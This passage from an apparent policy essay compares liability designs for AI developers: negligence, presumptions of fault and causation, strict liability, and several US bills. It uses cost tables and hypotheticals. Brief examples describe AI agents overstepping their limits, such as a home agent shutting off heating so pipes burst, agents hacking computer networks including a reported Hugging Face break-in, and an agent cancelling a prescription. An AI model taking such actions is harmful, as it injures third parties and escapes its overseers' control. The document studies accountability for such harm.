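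A developer that causes a very large harm can lose no more than it owns. Ramakrishnan describes a developer worth $5bn whose model could cause a $200bn catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, which reduce the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, 0.5% or 0.1%. The last two columns below show what it would expect to spend on safety and liability together if its losses are capped at $5bn. The negligence column assumes that courts make no mistakes and accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

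| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200m |

The developer chooses the basic programme under strict liability but the advanced one under negligence, because the advanced programme would then clear it of all liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence works better when a developer might go bankrupt.

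However, Ramakrishnan also expects negligence to give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, which his figures don't support. Without any safety programme, the developer expects to lose only $100m, so no liability rule could make it worth spending $200m. The advanced programme would also lose its advantage if courts made careless developers pay 80% of the time and careful ones 20%, as in the first example. The basic programme would then cost the developer $50m and the advanced one $55m.

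Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing ruin after causing a disaster might gamble on a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive the lawsuits. A presumption that made the company more likely to lose those lawsuits could strengthen that temptation. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms, but probably no insurer would cover $200bn. For catastrophes on that scale, presumptions cannot replace safety rules that a regulator enforces before release.

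### Looking for bad news

Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that finds a danger creates evidence that its model can cause harm and that the company knew about it, and this knowledge can also expose the company to punitive damages. Society depends heavily on developers to find these dangers because they have most of the expertise and information.

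Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a serious flaw that would cause $20m of expected harm. A test to find the flaw costs $1m and repairing it costs $5m. Testing, and repairing the flaw if it exists, would cost $2m on average and prevent $4m of expected harm. Under ordinary negligence, if claimants win 30% of the time, a developer that does not test expects to pay $1.2m in damages, which is less than the $2m cost of testing and repair. Under a presumption of fault, if claimants win 80% of the time against a developer that did not test, it expects to pay $3.2m, so it saves money by testing.

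The presumption can therefore reverse the incentive, but only if the developer must show that it tested for the kind of danger that caused the harm. If any test will do, the developer will choose easy ones. If the paperwork from those tests reduces the claimants' chance of winning to 35%, the developer expects to pay $1.4m if it doesn't look for the danger, and will again prefer not to look.

There is some evidence that tests already have value in court. In the Raine family's lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI said that the model had been thoroughly tested before release. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable or unpreventable. The defendants all argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. Even without a presumption, a developer needs some tests to support that argument, but this does not show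 that it will look hard for the worst problems.

Strict liability also makes testing before release worthwhile, since an untested model would cost the developer $4m in the same example. But once an accident has happened, strict liability gives the developer a strong reason not to find out whether its model caused it. Finding out can no longer prevent the accident, and it may give the claimant proof of causation, the one fact they still need.

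A presumption of causation strengthens the developer's incentive to investigate once somebody has sued, because the developer will lose if nobody finds the cause, and an investigation might clear it. Hay and Spier describe a similar case in which both sides could show the court a reliable recording. If the court will decide for the claimant when nobody shows the recording, a defendant will produce it if it proves their innocence. If the defendant does not produce it, the court can infer that it does not clear them. The incentive is weaker if the developer can investigate privately and reveal only what helps it, so its strength depends on the disclosure rules for replays and logs.

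No presumption gives a developer a reason to reveal an accident that nobody else has connected to its model. Suppose the accident caused $1m of damage and the victims have a 25% chance of discovering the connection. Staying quiet costs the developer $250,000 on average, while telling the victims costs the full $1m. Disclosure would be cheaper only if courts awarded more than four times the damage when victims discovered a concealed connection.

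Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages of this kind for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, and for those that do not hire independent investigators. Another option is to make directors personally liable after certain catastrophes if the company had not hired such investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts these measures would be enough and wants the law to require investigation, with independent experts or officials checking the work. That seems right for the largest risks, since extra damages mean little to a company that is already bankrupt. For ordinary accidents, a presumption of fault that only relevant tests can rebut, together with extra damages for concealment, would correct much of the problem.

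### The designs compared

The effects below are theoretical unless the last column says otherwise.

| Design | Care | Release | Testing and records | What people have observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Weak when claimants cannot get evidence | Discourages little | Often rewards not looking | OpenAI has cited its safety tests in court |
| Presumption of fault, rebutted by relevant evidence | Strong, sometimes excessive | Discourages slightly | Rewards relevant tests | No measured effect on AI developers |
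| Presumption of fault, rebutted by paperwork | No better, and possibly worse | Discourages slightly | Rewards certificates and easy tests | No measured effect on AI developers |
| Presumption of causation, hard to rebut | Strong | Discourages too much if most losses have other causes | Rewards finding the cause, but also selective disclosure | Gas drillers tested nearby water; nobody has shown that they drilled more carefully |
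| Proportional liability | Strong if courts know each model's true share | Charges the right total | Depends on good accident data | No measured effect on AI developers |
| Presumption of control | Depends on what rebuts it | Could favour open weights if it covers only hosted models | Rewards logs of what deployers change | Uber changed its app when it faced a presumption of employment |
| Strict liability | Strong, up to what the developer can pay | Can block useful models | Rewards tests before release, discourages tracing harm afterwards | No measured effect on AI developers |

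## Strict liability and legal shields as alternatives

If a legislature adopted strict liability, a developer's care would be irrelevant, so the law would not need to presume anything about it. The neighbour would not have to find out how the developer tested its model, and the developer could not use good test results as a defence. American lawmakers and campaigners have drafted several proposals of this kind. Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits or leave the law as it is.

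### Weil's comparison with dynamite

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who doubts that negligence can deal with unpredictable AI, has argued for strict liability since at least 2024. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the examples of blasting rock near a house and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does either must pay for the harm it causes, even after taking reasonable precautions. The law calls such activities "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and create large risks for other people even when done carefully. Weil would treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

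The comparison suits agents that can attack computer networks better than agents that run boilers.

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps in current American law. A claimant must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond the claimant's own loss. A presumption of fault would narrow the first gap but not the second.

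The second gap matters for disasters too large for any company to pay for. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises Weil's answer: strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. Suppose an agent breaks into a power company's computers and does $5m of damage, and one such break-in in 1,000 would cause a $50bn blackout. A court couldn't collect $50bn from a developer worth $5bn, but it could add $50m, a thousandth of $50bn, to the damages for each smaller break-in, so that the developer paid for the risk while still solvent. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests putting part of such awards into an AI safety fund, which would also reduce the power company's windfall.

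The size of the award depends on the chance of a blackout, which nobody knows. If that chance were one in 100,000, the extra damages would be $500,000 instead of $50m, and a court would have little evidence for choosing between the two. Weil also accepts that liability deters large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely accidents. If a model behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, a court would have no earlier accident for which to award damages.

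### A model bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a narrower proposal in July 2026. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a developer is strictly liable if its model causes any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
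- serious injury to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Only the companies that train or control these models would pay. Deployers and users would be exempt, and any contract requiring them to reimburse the developer would be void. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by someone else's modified version.

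The neighbour could almost never use this bill. At $40,000 a home, a model would have to flood 25,000 homes within a year to cause $1 billion in damage. The owners of the 2,500 homes frozen by the flaw in the earlier example would have to rely on ordinary law.

The threshold also makes causation harder to prove. Suppose pipes burst in 40,000 homes running the same agent, causing $1.6 billion in damage, but the agent caused only 30% of the bursts. The agent then caused $480 million of the damage, which is below the threshold. To show that the threshold was met, each owner would have to prove what happened in thousands of other homes as well as their own.

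Computing power is a crude measure of danger because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A new model just under the limit could be more dangerous than an older one above it.

For other losses, a companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply product liability. The frontier developer would count as the model's manufacturer unless a third party had altered it substantially and unforeseeably. Courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together. But claimants would have to prove a defect. The first bill does not require this because the evidence is "locked inside" the laboratories.

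### The CLAIM Act draft

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which is aimed at AI agents, on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). It would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Its terms may change before Trahan introduces a bill.

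In the burst-pipe case, a rule like this would make the developer's test results irrelevant. It would probably settle most of the dispute over control, since the developer would be liable for what its agent did. But the neighbour would still need the deployer's log to prove that the agent turned off the heating, and would have to address the old valve's possible role in the damage.

Causation can also be hard to prove after a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. Suppose the attackers included a trained biologist, read textbooks and questioned three companies' models over a year. The victims would have to prove that a particular model caused the attack, even though the attackers may be dead and each company holds its own record of the conversations.

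A presumption of causation could help here. It might apply once the plaintiff proves that a model gave the attackers specific help with a step they had already failed at. The developer could rebut it by proving that the attackers would have found the same help elsewhere. Europe's product liability directive already combines strict liability with presumptions, and either American proposal could do the same.

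### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a more traditional bill in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* treats AI systems as products and gives claimants four ways to sue a developer:

| Claim | What the claimant must prove besides causation |
|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer took too little care and, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable, a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk |
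| Inadequate warnings | The developer gave careless instructions or warnings about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen |
| Broken promise | The product did not match an express warranty |
| Dangerous defect | The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it |

Only the last claim imposes strict liability. In all four, the claimant has the burden of persuasion on causation.

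The bill also contains a version of *res ipsa loquitur*. A court may infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if such incidents ordinarily result from defects and this one did not result solely from other causes. The neighbour would have to show that the valve was not the only cause, which is easier than showing that it played no part. The inference applies only to claims of careless design, though a claimant who alleges a dangerous defect would need it just as much.

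The bill's definition of harm is broader than Europe's because it includes financial and reputational injury. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. Hugging Face would apparently have no claim of its own, even though the bill's definition of "claimant" includes companies.

The company that built the home-management agent would probably count as a developer, because the term covers anyone who designs or codes an AI system. A company that only deploys an agent would be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. It might also have to pay damages in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, and could then try to recover the money from that developer. This would protect a claimant whose only other defendant was a foreign company that ignored the lawsuit.

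According to PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill had five sponsors by May 2026, two from each party and one independent, but no recorded votes.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley has since introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy, as Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents under both criminal and civil law.

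Accounts of the bill differ on how careless a developer would have to be to be liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as covering reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. Stanciuc describes liability for developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence.

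The difference would matter greatly after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a claimant would have to prove that OpenAI's staff knew of the danger and went ahead, not merely that they should have noticed the agents' message boards. The best evidence would be in the company's internal messages, so claimants would need disclosure even more than in a negligence case. Prosecutors could not rely on a presumption of recklessness either, because they have to prove guilt.

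The bill would still fill a gap, because the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule and improve it, partly through the malfunction doctrine described earlier. He argues that negligence is general enough to suit models that can do almost anything, and that it accounts for benefits to outsiders better than strict liability does.

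Those benefits matter especially when users misuse a model. An agent that can phone a bank and argue on a customer's behalf can also be used to phone pensioners and impersonate their bank. A developer that had to pay for every fraud might withdraw the agent, even if it helped far more people than it hurt. Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay only if it had failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as stopping the agent from claiming to work for a bank.

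But the pensioners would then bear the remaining losses, because fraudsters are hard to find and often have no money. LawAI told the US Senate that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI. A supporter of strict liability could add that if the agent benefits the public, the government could subsidise it, which would be fairer than leaving the pensioners with the losses.

Much of the disagreement is about who benefits from AI. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, argues that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable systems, while most of the risk falls on third parties. If that is right, strict liability would block few useful models, but if outsiders receive large benefits, as Ramakrishnan thinks, it could block many. The share of benefits that goes to outsiders probably varies by type of agent, and nobody has measured it.

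Ramakrishnan also points out that product liability may not cover theft of a model's weights, open-source releases or a company's internal use of its own model. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability may not cover internal use because it depends on a defect "at the time of sale or distribution". Internal tests like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in may involve neither.

The two scholars also disagree about regulation. In 2024 Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be central because it directly addresses the main problem with frontier AI. Another advantage of liability is that officials don't need to know in advance which precautions work. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so Ramakrishnan's case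 for independent checks beforehand is stronger when the harm is more than any company could pay for.

### The RISE Act and other shields

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims if they disclose information about their models. It covers AI that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use in their work. According to NBC News, Lummis said these professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make." The bill would not apply to self-driving vehicles or protect developers that act recklessly or engage in wilful misconduct.

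This is a reasonable way to treat software that only gives advice. If a developer discloses that its program often misses small tumours, a radiologist can look at the scan again. The disclosure may prevent the injury, whereas a presumption usually brings documents to light only after someone has been hurt.

The reasoning behind the shield is weaker for agents, because nobody approves each of their actions. If an agent cancels a patient's prescription overnight, the doctor may have made no decision that a court could examine. If the doctor was careful and the developer was careless but not reckless, the patient might have nobody to sue. To get past the shield, the patient would have to prove that the developer was reckless, again with evidence that the developer holds.

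Some state bills would create safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it has met stated requirements. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* gives the example of following the AI risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A full safe harbour is stronger than the presumption of reasonable care in Colorado's 2024 law, because a claimant can rebut the presumption but not the safe harbour.

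Pearson (2026) would shield end users instead of developers from negligence claims, because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. In the burst-pipe case, this would protect the householder and leave the neighbour to pursue the two companies. The developer's evidence would then matter more, since the neighbour could no longer fall back on a claim against the householder.

### Relying on existing law

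The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," according to Stanciuc. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Trump also wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

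The best argument for this approach is that courts can adapt existing legal principles to AI agents. Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, called this flexibility the "genius" of the common law at a Senate hearing on 30 September. But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who pays for the harm a rogue agent causes or how careful a developer must be.

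Lawsuits can substitute for safety rules only if injured people have a realistic chance of winning. A presumption of fault therefore fits the administration's position better than it may seem. It would make the creators' liability easier to enforce without creating an agency or telling anyone how to build a model.

Another objection is that differences among state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) attributes this argument to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas. A uniform federal presumption would meet the objection, but the AI LEAD Act would meet it only partly, because states could still give claimants stronger protection.

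### How the alternatives compare with a presumption

| Approach | What the victim proves | What a careful developer pays | Cost of deciding claims | Rare catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing negligence law | Carelessness and causation | Little beyond legal costs | High | Developer can lose only what it owns |
| Presumption of fault | The trigger and causation | The cost of showing its care, and some mistaken verdicts | Lower for the victim, higher for the developer | Same limit |
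| Weil's proposal | Causation | The harm its models cause, plus insurance | No inquiry into care, but punitive damages are hard to calculate | Smaller accidents pay for some of the risk in advance |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Causation, and enough harm to reach the threshold | Nothing below the threshold, all the harm above it | High if the threshold is in dispute | Covered, up to what the developer owns |
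| CLAIM Act draft | Causation | The harm its agents cause | No inquiry into care | Developer can lose only what it owns |
| AI LEAD Act | Causation, and carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Harm from dangerous defects | High if experts dispute alternative designs | Same limit |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Causation, and recklessness or a lack of reasonable limits | Little beyond legal costs | High | Criminal penalties as well as damages |
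| RISE Act, where it applies | Causation, and recklessness or wilful misconduct | The cost of disclosure | Low for claims that the shield ends early | No special rule |

In the earlier numerical example, the careful developer pays $4m under strict liability and $0.8m under a presumption of fault. Weil's supporters would reply that somebody has to bear the cost of the harm, and that a developer can include it in its prices while the neighbour downstairs cannot. This reply is strong when an agent's benefits go mainly to its buyers, but weaker when the agent also protects people who never pay for it.

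Strict liability saves the most money in isolated accidents. Suppose experts would charge $20,000 to assess the developer's testing and $5,000 to assess the valve. Strict liability would make the first assessment unnecessary, cutting the neighbour's expert costs from $25,000 to $5,000, which could decide whether a $40,000 claim is worth bringing. But if the same flaw froze 2,500 homes, their owners could share the report on testing for $8 each, while every valve would still need its own inspection. Groningen's experience also suggests that proving causation can be expensive by itself.

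A presumption of fault would probably change little after a catastrophe. Governments would investigate whether or not anyone sued, and a developer facing $200bn in claims would go bankrupt under any of these rules. Criminal penalties might influence executives in a way that damages cannot, provided they apply to individuals as well as companies, because executives can be imprisoned even if their company is bankrupt.
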